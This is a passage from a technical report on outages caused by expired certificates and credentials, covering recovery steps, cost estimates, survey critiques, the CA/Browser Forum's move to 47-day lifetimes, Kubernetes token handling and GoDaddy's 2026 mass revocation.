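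5. Readmit clients in stages, and watch the load before admitting more.
6. Count the machines that are still failing, and reverse every emergency measure. Add the new credential to the inventory. Mozilla's emergency intermediate was itself due to expire in 2025.

Step 5 prevents a rush of reconnections like the one that slowed the recovery of Teams. Suppose a million clients have lost access and the servers can handle 2,000 sign-ins a second. If the clients signed in one after another at that rate, all of them would be back in a little over eight minutes. But if every client retries every ten seconds, the servers receive 100,000 attempts a second, fifty times what they can handle, and may fail again. If each client instead waits a random time of up to 20 minutes, the servers receive an average of about 830 attempts a second, which is within their capacity.

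Clients need this random delay in their software before the outage, because the operator may be unable to reach them once they disconnect. If they lack it, the operator can instead admit one region or group of accounts at a time and turn the others away at the edge of the network, where refusing them takes little effort.

### Turning off date checks and setting clocks back

Turning off the date check during an outage can restore service quickly if the operator controls the program that does the checking. The safest way is to exempt only the expired certificate, identified by its serial number, until a set date. The program continues to check everything else.

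Turning off the expiry check for all certificates also readmits any that expired years ago, including those whose keys have since leaked. Many programs have no separate setting for dates, only one that turns off all certificate checks, which lets anyone who can intercept the connection pose as the server. Even a change limited to dates needs care. When Mozilla removed its expiry check in 2016, the reviewer had to make sure that the "expired" error, which the program would now ignore, could not hide a more serious one, such as an invalid signature.

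Such exceptions also tend to remain in place after the emergency ends. Mozilla's change in 2016 was deliberate and permanent, but three years later its staff misremembered which certificates it covered. Whoever turns off a check should record exactly what the exception covers and the date the check will be turned back on.

Setting the clock back makes the expired certificate look current without any change to the software. It worked for some Chromecast owners but was less useful with Firefox. A user reported on Launchpad that it let new add-ons install but did not restore the ones Firefox had already disabled.

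Setting a clock back also makes newer certificates fail because they are not yet valid. A later Mozilla bug report describes this happening to an add-on whose certificate was valid from December 2020 to December 2030. Firefox had ignored the expiry of add-on certificates since 2016, but it still rejected any whose start date was in the future.

On a server, the false date can also make expired tokens valid again, break the one-time codes that staff use to log in, and cause scheduled jobs to run twice. Log entries get the wrong times, which makes it harder to work out what happened. Most machines correct their clocks automatically from a time server, so the certificate may fail again within minutes or hours. Setting the clock back is therefore best kept for a single isolated device, such as one that has to start once to receive its new certificate. The operator should correct the clock before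 reconnecting the device to anything else.

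## Estimating how often expiry causes outages and what they cost

To decide how much to spend on inventories, laboratory tests and spare repair channels, an operator needs to know how often expired credentials stop a service and what each failure costs. The best figures from outside the certificate industry come from two studies of Microsoft's own incidents, and both use categories broader than expiry.

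### Two studies of Microsoft's incidents

*AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 services of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. From 2020 on, a team of two to four people read the reports on each incident, asked the engineers about anything unclear and tagged every contributing factor. Incidents had an average of 3.6 factors, so the shares of incidents involving each factor add up to more than 100 per cent.

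About 7 per cent of the incidents, or roughly 144, involved authentication or authorisation. Customers were affected for 21 hours on average. This category would include expired certificates, but also wrongly set permissions and faults in login services. The most common detailed tag, at 34 per cent, was a missing alert, which covers any fault that nobody was monitoring for. A missed expiry date is only one example.

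The researchers used 346 detailed tags, and expiry is not among the ten most common. The tenth most common applied to 5 per cent of incidents, so if expiry has a single tag of its own, that tag applied to no more than about 5 per cent, or roughly 100 incidents in two years.

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied severe incidents at Microsoft Teams and assigned each a single cause. In a talk on the study, Satarin (2023) lists authentication failure as the cause of 4.6 per cent of 152 incidents, or seven. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent, and some of the seven may have had nothing to do with expiry.

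Both studies cover only severe incidents, so they leave out minor failures such as an expired certificate on an internal tool. Ghosh and colleagues also excluded about 35 per cent of incidents because the reviews were incomplete. If engineers write less when the cause is obvious, this probably removed some expiry outages. Microsoft also has more automation than most companies, so the share of incidents caused by expiry may well be higher elsewhere. The incidents date from 2022 or earlier. Since then, certificate lifetimes have become shorter, which pushes the number of outages up, and automatic renewal has become more common, which pushes it down.

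### Surveys by companies that sell certificate management

The newer figures come from two companies that sell certificate management software and profit when customers worry about expiry. DigiCert, which is also a CA, published survey results in July 2025 (DigiCert, 2025) and the following year's results in *Certificate Management at 47-day Speed* (2026). CyberArk, whose software also manages keys and tokens, commissioned its survey in January 2025 (CyberArk, 2025). The table follows the wording of the published results, which do not include the full questions.

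| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert, 2025 | Sample size not given | Downtime from certificate-related incidents in the last year | 45% |
| | | Outages due specifically to expired certificates | 37.5% |
| DigiCert, 2026 | 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | Downtime due to certificate mismanagement | 40% |
| | | An outage due to an expired certificate | 34% |
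| CyberArk, 2025 | 1,201 security and IT decision-makers in six countries, at organisations with 500 or more employees | At least one certificate-related outage in the past year | 72% |
| | | Such outages every month | 67% |
| | | Such outages every week | 45% |

CyberArk's 72 per cent is about twice DigiCert's 34 per cent, partly because CyberArk counted every certificate-related outage, including those caused by a missing intermediate certificate or an untrusted root. CyberArk also excluded small organisations, which have fewer certificates that can fail. Neither company defines an outage in its published results, so one respondent may count a test server that failed for ten minutes while another counts only failures that customers noticed.

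The choice of sample alone can change a survey figure substantially. In DigiCert's survey of 1,001 people, 56 per cent were very or extremely concerned about certificate expiry. DigiCert published another survey in June 2026, of more than 400 senior staff at organisations with over 1,000 employees. *DigiCert warns on certificate sprawl & outage risk* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of them were very or extremely concerned about outages from expiry.

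CyberArk's monthly and weekly figures are hard to believe. If 72 per cent had at least one outage and 67 per cent had them monthly, only 5 per cent had outages less often than once a month. Certificates rarely fail on such a regular schedule, and many companies would probably have had one or two outages in the year. For Asia and the Pacific, Intelligent CISO printed figures of 74 per cent monthly and 77 per cent weekly, which are impossible if anyone with weekly outages also counts as having monthly ones.

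DigiCert's 2026 results have a similar problem. Only 40 per cent of companies reported downtime due to certificate mismanagement, yet nearly three-quarters reported at least five hours of certificate-related downtime. Perhaps only the affected companies answered the question about hours. If so, closer to 30 per cent of all companies surveyed had at least five hours of downtime.

DigiCert also argues that certificate incidents are becoming more expensive. The share of respondents whose most significant incident cost more than $250,000 rose from 18.5 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in 2026. This is a rise of 4.5 percentage points, though the company's report also gives it as 18 per cent and its press release, DigiCert (2026), as 5 per cent. The rise may not reflect a real change. If the 2025 survey had only 300 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of five points.

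DigiCert's 34 per cent is the most useful of these figures because it covers only expiry. If outages happen independently and at a steady rate, it corresponds to 0.42 outages per company per year, or about one every two and a half years. Because DigiCert collected the data, this rate is better used as a high estimate than a typical one.

### What O2 paid and what it wanted from Ericsson

O2's outage in December 2018 shows how little of an outage's cost appears in the operator's accounts. O2 paid no fine, but it offered its customers compensation. According to *O2 data services back online with compensation inbound* (Pham, 2018), monthly subscribers, including small businesses, would get back two days' charges by the end of January, and pay-as-you-go customers would get 10 per cent extra credit when they topped up.

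O2 (2019) reported revenue of £6,007 million for 2018, or about £33 million every two days. That includes handsets, pay-as-you-go credit and fees from other operators, none of which O2 was refunding, so refunding monthly subscribers for two days must have cost considerably less. Someone who paid £20 a month got back about £1.30.

Compensation for customers of other companies that use O2's network depended on their provider. According to SimplySwitch, giffgaff set up a goodwill fund and let customers take their share as credit or give it to charity. Tesco Mobile promised 2 GB of data in January, and Sky gave its customers unlimited data on 8 December, two days after the outage began.

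O2 wanted compensation from Ericsson. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that the claim could reach £100 million, but called the figure speculation, and Ericsson declined to comment on it. A £100 million claim would be at least three times the cost of the refund, so it would have to include other losses, such as missed sales or damage to O2's reputation.

How the claim ended is not publicly clear. Neither O2's 2018 results nor Ofcom's November 2019 decision mentions a payment from Ericsson. O2's parent company, Telefónica, praised its British business when presenting its annual results in February 2019, but the prepared remarks in its *January-December 2018 Results Conference Call Transcript* (2021) do not mention the outage.

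One possible sign of a settlement is in O2's results for the last quarter of 2018. Operating profit before depreciation grew by 23.9 per cent, or by 16.1 per cent without what O2 called "non-recurrent events". On the simplest reading, those events added about £29 million to profit. O2 did not name them, and they could just as well have been a property sale or a tax adjustment. The companies may have settled later, perhaps through discounts on equipment, or O2 may have dropped the claim.

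O2 does not seem to have lost many customers. About 1.0 per cent of its contract customers left each month in the last quarter of 2018, and O2 (2019) reported 0.9 per cent for the next quarter. Total connections rose from 32.6 to 32.7 million. However, some unhappy customers were probably tied to contracts and may have left later.

### Why credits understate the harm

The operator loses the credits it gives, the staff time it spends on repair and the business it would otherwise have had. Its customers lose whatever they could not do during the outage, and people who are not customers can lose too. Transport for London used O2's network, and ITPro reports that O2's outage blacked out the arrival times at bus stops. A passenger there who used another phone network had no contract with O2 and received no credit.

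Many business contracts promise a service-level credit, a discount that applies when a service falls below an agreed standard. These credits are based on the price of the service, as were O2's, although O2 gave them as a gesture of goodwill. A customer's loss depends on how it uses the service. If a courier firm has 20 phones at £20 a month each, its refund for two days is about £26, whether its drivers spent the day delivering parcels from paper lists or lost £1,500 of work.

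The refund probably didn't cover the total harm, because it averaged only a little over a pound per customer for a service that people use for work, payments and directions. It did exceed the losses of some customers, such as those who spent the day on Wi-Fi and noticed nothing.

Customers with a larger loss could claim more. SimplySwitch told them to collect solid evidence, such as receipts or screenshots, and to go to the ombudsman if the company had not settled the complaint within eight weeks. Someone who had to pay for a taxi could show a receipt, but someone who missed out on work would not have one. Few people will pursue a complaint for two months over £15.

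An estimate of total harm should exclude credits and supplier payments, because they only move a loss from one party to another. If a customer loses £10 and O2 refunds £1.30, the total loss is still £10, of which O2 bears £1.30. The operator's own costs do include the credits, minus any payment from a supplier.

### A worked estimate for an online shop

For example, an online shop might sell goods worth £5,000 an hour on average, or about £44 million a year, and keep 30 per cent after paying for the goods. If its website's certificate expires, all sales stop. The yearly cost of these outages to the shop is the number of outages a year multiplied by the cost of each one, which is the lost margin plus the cost of the repair.

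| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages per year | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Hours per outage | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Margin lost per hour | £750 | £1,500 | £4,500 |
| Repair and goodwill, per outage | £1,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| **Cost of one outage** | £4,000 | £15,500 | £114,500 |
| **Cost per year** | £160 | £1,900 | £48,000 |

The assumptions are:

- **Outages per year.** The high value is DigiCert's 34 per cent, converted to a rate. The low value comes from the Azure study, whose 468 services had about 2.2 high-impact incidents each per year. If 7 per cent of those involved authentication and a quarter of that 7 per cent was expiry, the rate is 0.04. The quarter is a guess. The middle value, one outage in eight years, is the geometric mean of the other two.
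- **Hours per outage.** SoftBank needed a little over four hours and Teams almost seven. The high value is the mean for authentication incidents in the Azure study.
- **Margin lost per hour.** The shop earns £1,500 in an average hour. In the low case, half the buyers come back later. In the middle case, half come back but the outage falls at a time twice as busy as average. In the high case, it falls in the busiest week of the year, at three times the average, and nobody comes back.
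- **Repair and goodwill.** These are guesses at staff time, vouchers and outside help.

The high figure is 300 times the low one. The true cost is unlikely to be near either end, because four values would all have to be extreme at once, but the high case still matters most to the budget. If the shop gives the low and high cases a 25 per cent chance each and the middle case 50 per cent, the expected cost is about £13,000 a year, and the high case accounts for more than 90 per cent of it.

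That is enough to pay for automatic renewal and a monitor that reads the certificates in use, which take a few days to set up, but not for a full-time certificate manager. DigiCert cites a Forrester study it commissioned, in which a composite organisation earned a 312 per cent return on DigiCert's software over three years. But that organisation saved more than 160,000 hours of manual work, far more than this shop could ever spend on certificates.

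The shop can improve the estimate by searching the text of its past incident reports for words such as "expired" and "certificate", rather than relying on the category someone chose at the time. In a sample of 1,241 incident reviews at Microsoft, Dogga and colleagues found that engineers had chosen the wrong category in 29 per cent. Certificate outages may also be filed under an unexpected category. In DigiCert's 2026 survey, 57 per cent of organisations filed them under IT infrastructure and only 17 per cent under security.

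The calculation includes only the shop's losses. Losses to others matter little here because most buyers can go to another website, but for a phone network they would probably be the largest item. The calculation also assumes that expiry stops sales. If an expired certificate stopped only traffic inspection, as at Equifax, the outage itself would cost nothing, but undetected data theft could cost far more than any figure in the table.

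### Expiry compared with other causes

Severe incidents usually have causes other than expiry. In the Teams study, code bugs caused 27.0 per cent of incidents, almost six times as many as authentication failures did. Failures in other services that Teams depended on caused 16.4 per cent, infrastructure 15.8 per cent, deployment errors 13.2 per cent and configuration bugs 12.5 per cent.

The Azure study also includes the average duration for each category. Multiplying this by the category's share gives a rough measure of how much the category contributes to the total time customers are affected.

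| Category in the Azure study | Share of incidents | Mean hours to end the impact | Share × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in code, configuration or instructions | 50% | 58 | 29.0 |
| Human error, or a flawed or missing process | 18% | 123 | 22.1 |
| Failure of another service | 37% | 16 | 5.9 |
| Data centre events, such as power cuts | 4% | 70 | 2.8 |
| Too much load | 14% | 13 | 1.8 |
| Authentication and authorisation | 7% | 21 | 1.5 |

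An incident with several factors appears in several rows, each time with its full duration, and the figures are not weighted by the number of customers affected. Even so, mistakes in code and configuration contribute about twenty times as much incident time as all authentication problems combined, and expiry is only one of those problems. A company that cut back on code testing to pay for a large certificate programme would probably have more outages.

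Expiry still deserves attention because it is easier to prevent than code bugs, which testing can't fully catch. One unnamed Azure team told Dogga and colleagues that services with "high maturity in certificate management had fewer outages". This is weak evidence that better certificate management prevented outages, since teams that manage certificates well probably manage everything else well too.

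A single expiry can also affect more of a service than an average suggests. Most code bugs affect one feature or one region, and engineers often release new code in stages to limit the damage, but when a shared certificate expires, it fails everywhere at once. Rolling back a recent change was the most common remedy in the Teams study, ending 22.4 per cent of incidents, but it seldom fixes an expiry. An operator whose whole service depends on one certificate should therefore budget for the high case, even if it has never had an expiry outage.

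## Choosing a lifetime under pressure to lengthen it

After an expiry outage, someone usually proposes longer lifetimes, because a certificate that lasts twice as long needs half as many renewals. Public websites are losing that option. In the 2000s, according to Sectigo, customers could buy certificates valid for six or eight years. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. Operators can still choose the lifetimes of their internal certificates, tokens, application secrets and devices.

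### The case for long lifetimes

Every renewal changes a working system, and the change can go wrong even when it is made on time. In 2019, browser makers wanted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates from 825 days to about 13 months, and DigiCert asked its customers for comments. Hollebeek (2019) posted their replies in *Ballot SC22*. One customer had recently suffered a day-long outage on a critical system while trying to replace a certificate, and was relieved not to face the job again for two years. Another needed weeks to redeploy certificates across its many systems.

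Some equipment cannot renew its own certificates. Customers mentioned storage networks and serial console servers, which give engineers an alternative way to access other machines. One company had to copy each new certificate to its web firewall and knew of no program that would do it. An educational institution used a public certificate on the servers that log people in to its network, and each replacement caused trouble for staff and students. A private CA would have allowed a longer lifetime, but the institution would have had to install the CA's root certificate on everyone's own device.

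The people who renew certificates gain little from doing so. A shop's staff or consultant carries out the renewals, but if a thief copies the shop's private key, much of the harm falls on visitors whose traffic the thief intercepts. Most small companies will never have a key stolen, so they notice only the expense of renewal. Several customers complained that Google and Apple, which backed the shorter limit, could afford that expense far more easily.

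When certificates need frequent renewal, tired staff take shortcuts such as reusing the old key or emailing the new one to a colleague. One customer compared frequent renewal to forced password changes, which lead people to pick weaker passwords. The comparison is only partly right, because software generates each new key at random and later keys are as strong as the first.

### The case for short lifetimes

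A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful, which matters because revocation can be slow even when everyone knows about the theft. In early 2025, hanno complained on Mozilla's public issue tracker, under the title *GoDaddy*, that the certificate authority GoDaddy had not revoked certificates with leaked keys days after it received the first reports. GoDaddy's address for such reports did not accept emails with attachments.

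A short certificate lifetime limits the use of a stolen key only if the operator creates a new key at every renewal. A certificate is public, so if the operator renews it with the old key, the thief can download the new certificate and keep using the stolen key. A thief who still has access to the server can copy the new key as well. Short lifetimes therefore help most when a key is stolen once, for example from a lost backup disk.

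Shorter lifetimes also mean that certificates a CA should never have issued expire sooner. Under the 2019 rules, a CA could reuse a check of the applicant for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) pointed out that a mistake could therefore take four and a half years to disappear. From March 2029, a CA will be able to reuse a check of the domain for up to 10 days and then issue a certificate valid for up to 47, a total of 57 days.

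Frequent renewal also keeps people in practice. One DigiCert customer who favoured the change said it would spare the operations team from relearning the job every 800 days. Others expected it to push companies into automating. If they are right, operators should miss a smaller share of renewals as the number of renewals rises.

### A worked comparison

The figures here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an operator has 1,000 certificates and misses 1 per cent of its renewals. The number of certificates that lapse each year is:

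lapses = certificates × (365 ÷ days between renewals) × miss rate

If the operator renews every 398 days, it will have 1,000 × (365 ÷ 398) × 0.01, or about 9, lapses a year. If it renews every 31 days, it will have about 118. The table adds the two intermediate limits and the staff time, assuming that each renewal takes half an hour by hand. The first row is based on renewal just before expiry, and the others on renewal after two thirds of the lifetime.

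| Maximum lifetime | Days between renewals | Renewals per year | Lapses at a 1% miss rate | Hours of manual work | Miss rate that keeps lapses at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 | 917 | 9 | 460 | 1% |
| 200 days | 133 | 2,740 | 27 | 1,370 | 0.33% |
| 100 days | 67 | 5,450 | 54 | 2,720 | 0.17% |
| 47 days | 31 | 11,770 | 118 | 5,890 | 0.08% |

The operator in the last row can miss only about one renewal in 1,300 if it is to have no more lapses than before. No manual process is likely to be that reliable, and doing these renewals by hand would take more than three full-time staff.

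A program that retries every day can keep lapses to about 0.08 per cent of renewals, because it has about 16 days between its first attempt and the certificate's expiry, and most faults clear in that time. The remaining lapses come from lasting faults, such as a blocked challenge. If 1 per cent of renewals run into one of these, staff have to repair about 92 per cent of them before the certificate expires. They can realistically do so if an alert reaches somebody on the first day, but not if nobody reads the alerts.

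The formula treats lapses as separate events, which suits forgotten renewals better than broken automation. If all 1,000 certificates depend on one DNS password, a single fault can block every renewal. Automation therefore tends to produce fewer but larger incidents.

Shorter lifetimes also reduce how long a thief can use a stolen key. If an operator renews every 398 days, a thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for another 199 days on average. If the operator uses 47-day certificates and renews them on day 31, the average is about 31 days. This change cuts the thief's time to about a sixth, but it also causes thirteen times as many lapses if the operator misses the same share of renewals.

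For an operator that renews by hand, that means 109 extra lapses a year in exchange for protection against a rare event, and the customers who objected were right to call it a bad bargain. If automation lowers the miss rate to 0.08 per cent, the operator gets the same protection with no extra lapses. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether renewal and deployment can be automated.

### Setting a minimum and a maximum

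An operator that is free to choose can work out a range of suitable lifetimes. The minimum depends on how much time it needs between the first renewal attempt and expiry. If it needs ten days and first tries to renew after two thirds of the lifetime, the lifetime must be at least 30 days. The maximum is the longest time the operator would tolerate a thief using a credential it could not revoke. If that is 60 days, any lifetime from 30 to 60 days will do.

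Sometimes no lifetime meets every requirement. Suppose an engineer has to visit an alarm panel to renew its certificate and comes every six months. The slack has to be about 180 days, so the lifetime has to be about 540 days, but the owner may want a stolen key to stop working within 90 days. The owner then has to find a way to renew remotely, or limit what the key can do, for example to reporting alarms from that one panel.

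### How the web chose 47 days

The CA/Browser Forum sets the rules for public web certificates by vote, counting CAs and browser makers separately. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the CAs that vote for or against it and a majority of the browser makers. According to Helme's *ballot sc22 reduce certificate lifetimes*, one CA voted for a 2017 proposal for one-year certificates and 24 voted against it. The members then agreed on a limit of 825 days, which took effect in early 2018.

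Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed the one-year limit again in 2019. All seven browser makers that voted supported it, but only 11 CAs did, while 20 opposed it and two abstained. Sleevi had already moved the starting date from March to April 2020, because some companies allow no changes to their systems until the end of February.

The CA Entrust set out its objections in Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*. It called the security problems hypothetical and said that nobody had produced a comprehensive analysis of the benefits. It also cited surveys in which three CAs had asked their own customers:

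| CA | Responses | Opposed | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 545 | 81% | 70% used none |
| Entrust | 573 | 83% | 75% used none |
| GoDaddy | 2,732 | 82% | 26% used at least some |

Entrust wanted a committee of browser makers, CAs and website owners to agree on measurements first, and then decide whether to shorten lifetimes.

In *Ballot SC22*, Sleevi (2019) asked whether DigiCert's survey had accompanied a post that misdescribed the purpose of the change and suggested it had little security benefit. That could have influenced the answers, but it would not explain why Entrust and GoDaddy got almost the same result. A better reason for caution is that the surveys asked only the people who would do the extra work, and not the website visitors whom the change would protect.

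Another participant in the debate, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC22* (2019), drew the opposite conclusion from the figures, arguing that many large customers were not prioritizing automation, so only a rule that covered all CAs at once was likely to work. This is plausible, because a single CA that shortened its certificate lifetimes would probably lose customers to its competitors.

DigiCert missed the voting deadline. Jeremy Rowley (2019), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC22*, apologised and said the company would have voted in favour, despite its customers' concerns. Its vote would not have changed the result.

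A few months later, Apple imposed the limit on its own. *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days* (2020) reports that Apple announced the decision at a CA/Browser Forum meeting in Bratislava. Apple's devices and Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 that lasted longer than 398 days, so public CAs could hardly keep selling two-year certificates. Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* (2020) explains that the limit applied only to certificates issued under roots that Apple ships with its systems, so companies with their own private CA could carry on as before.

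In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum approved the current schedule, with 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted yes. Six of the CAs in favour, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against a much milder proposal in 2019. Three others that had opposed that proposal, including Entrust, abstained in 2025.

In *shorter certificates are coming*, Helme credits the result to an open process that took account of the industry's comments. The four-year transition must have helped too, since it gave CAs time to prepare their customers. But Apple had also shown that a browser maker could shorten lifetimes after losing a vote, so a CA that voted no in 2025 could not expect to stop the change and might have had less influence over the timetable.

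Clint Wilson of Apple made the proposal. Wilson (2024) explained the 47-day figure in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*. An earlier draft had 45 days, and the two extra days let CAs issue 45-day certificates without running right up to the limit.

The evidence for the change was still thin. In the CA/Browser Forum's minutes (2025), Wilson agreed that widespread attacks would make it easier to convince people, but said that by then it would be too late. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 47 days rather than 100, a point some of the abstaining CAs raised.

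TWCA, a CA in Taiwan, told the forum that nobody could show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carried, and that cutting the lifetime from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It feared that some sites would give up encryption altogether, because browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small one for an unencrypted site. Helme dismissed this fear. SECOM, a Japanese CA, said it could not justify the extra cost of a 47-day lifetime over a 90-day one. Helme replied that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days, so the further cut makes no real difference to anyone who has automated.

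The voting thread, *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), contains two more doubts. IdenTrust supported full automation for domain-validated certificates, which confirm only control of a domain. It was not convinced that shorter lifetimes improved safety for certificates where the CA also checks the organisation behind the site. South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety (MOIS) expected better confidentiality but less reliable service, because of the extra work. Its message arrived after the deadline and did not count.

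Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | Maximum for all public web certificates falls from 398 to 200 days |
| 10 February 2027 | Let's Encrypt's default falls from 90 to 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | Maximum falls to 100 days |
| 2028 | Let's Encrypt's default falls to 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | Maximum falls to 47 days |

Let's Encrypt will not revoke any valid 90-day certificates and expects the last of them to expire on 11 May 2027. Subscribers have been able to try 64-day certificates on its test service since 14 October 2026.

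### Have outages risen since March 2026?

It is too early to tell whether the 200-day limit on certificate lifetimes has affected outages. The limit took effect on 15 March 2026, and a 200-day certificate issued that day expired on 1 October. An operator that used the new maximum and forgot to renew could not have had an outage from that lapse before then.

Many companies have not yet renewed a certificate under the shorter limits. CSC, which sells certificate and domain services, examined about 246,100 certificates at the world's 2,000 largest listed companies and found that about 41 per cent still had one-year lifetimes, according to CircleID's *Too Many Providers, More Moving Parts*. The last 398-day certificates will expire in mid-April 2027, when new ones will already be limited to 100 days. CSC also found that 55.8 per cent of the companies used three or more certificate providers on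 their main domain, so many will have to change several renewal processes at once.

The small fall in expiry outages between DigiCert's 2025 and 2026 surveys doesn't show how shorter lifetimes affect outages either, because the second survey covers at most a few weeks in which 200-day certificates were expiring. Outages among Let's Encrypt's subscribers won't provide evidence before February, since neither the 200-day nor the 100-day limit affects a 90-day certificate.

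An operator can collect its own evidence in the meantime by recording every renewal, failed attempt and lapse. The share of renewals missed matters more than the number of lapses. If renewals triple and lapses double, the process has become more reliable, though customers have more outages.

### Kubernetes turns an hour into a year

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, shortened the lifetime of its tokens and then lengthened it again. Each program gets a token to contact the central server. The original tokens never expired, so a stolen one worked for as long as the account existed. *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for their replacement, proposed tokens that last about an hour.

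Many existing programs read their token once, at start-up, and never looked at the file again. With one-hour tokens, all of these would have lost access soon after an upgrade. The designers therefore kept the one-hour schedule for renewal but let the server accept old tokens for much longer:

1. Kubernetes requests a token for each new program, with a lifetime slightly over an hour. The designers chose an unusual number so that the server could recognise these requests.
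2. The server issues a token that is valid for a year and writes the original deadline inside it.
3. The server reports the shorter lifetime, so Kubernetes fetches a new token after about 48 minutes and replaces the file.
4. An up-to-date program rereads the file. An old one keeps using its first token.
5. When a token arrives after its original deadline, the server accepts it and records which program sent it.

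Step 5 gives administrators a list of the programs they need to update. Once they have updated them all, they can turn the extension off and enforce the real deadline. This is a better way to lengthen a lifetime than changing the expiry date, because the list shows which programs still depend on the extra time.

But the extension is on by default, so administrators who never look at the list keep the one-year tokens. Tenable's *1.2.30 Ensure that the --service-account-extend-token-expiration parameter is set to false*, a security check, recommends turning the extension off because a stolen token could remain valid for a long time. Kubernetes limits the damage by tying each of these tokens to one running copy of a program, so the token stops working when that copy is deleted.

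The old programs still fail eventually. Alibaba Cloud warns customers that logins can fail once the year is over. AWS says the server rejects the token after 90 days on Amazon's Kubernetes service. A program that restarts every month gets a fresh token each time and never reaches either limit. The programs that fail have run for months without a restart, and by then few people will connect the failure with an upgrade the previous year.

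90 days is the better of the two choices. It gives a team a quarter to update its programs, and any failure comes while people still remember the upgrade. An administrator who wants to find the remaining old programs sooner can turn off the extension on a test system and leave the system running for two hours.

### Application secrets and devices that last for years

Teams often give application secrets a lifetime of several years because replacing one is awkward. A payroll program may use the same secret to log in to a bank from three machines, and if someone changes it on only two, the third can no longer log in. Over the years, copies also collect in scripts, backups and old emails. A longer lifetime therefore gives a thief more places to find the secret and makes it less likely that anyone will remember every copy when the secret expires.

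The best remedy is to make replacement easier. If the service accepts two secrets at once, the team can create a new one, move the machines over one at a time, check that nothing still uses the old one, and delete it. This requires no downtime, so the team can do it every few months. If the service accepts only one secret, every machine has to change at the same moment, which is a good reason to complain to the supplier.

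For devices, a ten-year certificate can be the worst choice. The people who set it up may have left by the time it expires, but many of the devices will still be in use. Google's Chromecast certificate lasted ten years. A manufacturer that can update its devices should renew well before expiry, and choose a lifetime short enough that it has to test the renewal while the product is still on sale.

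If a device can never be updated, its identity certificate should last longer than anybody could plausibly use the device, or have no real expiry date. The manufacturer then needs another way to shut out a stolen device, such as a list of blocked serial numbers on its own servers. This works because the device has to contact those servers anyway.

### GoDaddy replaces 400,000 certificates, October 2026

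A certificate can also become unusable long before its expiry date. In October 2026, someone outside GoDaddy noticed that some of its certificates did not match its published policy document. Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy: Subscriber Certificate Profiles Did Not Conform to CP/CPS* lists 404,607 affected certificates. The errors were in the policy identifiers and links to policy documents. Nobody had stolen a key, and the encryption was sound. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and resumed issuing them.

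The certificates already in use still broke the rules, which require a CA to revoke such certificates within five days and recommend doing so within 24 hours. GoDaddy began contacting customers by email, text message and telephone on 14 October, and had until 23:45 UTC on 18 October to revoke the certificates. It reported in Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy: Delayed Certificate Revocation* that it had revoked 170,566, or 42 per cent, by the deadline and 227,422 less than six hours later. GoDaddy could evidently revoke tens of thousands of certificates quickly, so the delay was probably mostly due to customers who had not yet installed replacements.

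GoDaddy later corrected the total to 403,643. By 22 October it had revoked 378,067 of them, and the other 25,576 had expired (Antipov, 2026, *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*). Some of the certificates were for Gibraltar government sites, which Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, also lists among those affected. Visitors to those sites could get a security warning or lose access. GoDaddy had to remind customers that a new certificate was not enough if the server still presented the old one.

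About 98 per cent of the certificates were domain-validated, the kind that is easiest to renew automatically. In GoDaddy's survey seven years earlier, only 26 per cent of customers had used any automation. Its incident reports don't include a current figure, but the need for telephone calls suggests that many customers still renew by hand.

Shorter lifetimes alone would not have prevented the rush. If every affected customer had renewed on a 31-day schedule, about 16 per cent of the certificates would have come up for routine renewal during the five days, compared with little more than 1 per cent on a 398-day schedule. Either way, most customers would have needed an unscheduled replacement. Only certificates that last about a week avoid the problem, and the rules exempt them from this kind of revocation because they expire so soon.

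Short lifetimes provide a renewal process that already works. A customer whose client checks with the CA for when to renew could have had new certificates in place within hours. The same client would have worked with 398-day certificates, but customers with those have had less reason to install it.

DigiCert had a similar case earlier, in 2024, when it found that it had left out an underscore in one of its domain checks. Rowley, in *DigiCert*, reported that the company had been working to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, but it delayed some of the revocations. Both errors were small, and it is fair to ask whether a faulty link in a document justifies warnings on government websites. A more flexible rule would make sense for faults that put nobody at risk, but it would not help with dangerous ones.

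In the same month as the GoDaddy revocation, major browsers blocked certificates from the CA eMudhra because weak encryption could have let attackers impersonate websites (Geller, 2026, *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*). A site that depended on such a certificate needed a new one immediately, however many days the old one had left.

An operator can measure how fast it could react by replacing every certificate on an ordinary working day. The measurement runs from the first request until an outside check finds none of the old serial numbers on any machine. The target should be 24 hours, because a CA must revoke a certificate within that time after learning that someone has stolen the key. The exercise should include at least one certificate from a second CA, in case the first has stopped issuing, as GoDaddy did.

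## Where AI systems depend on renewal and where it is proposed

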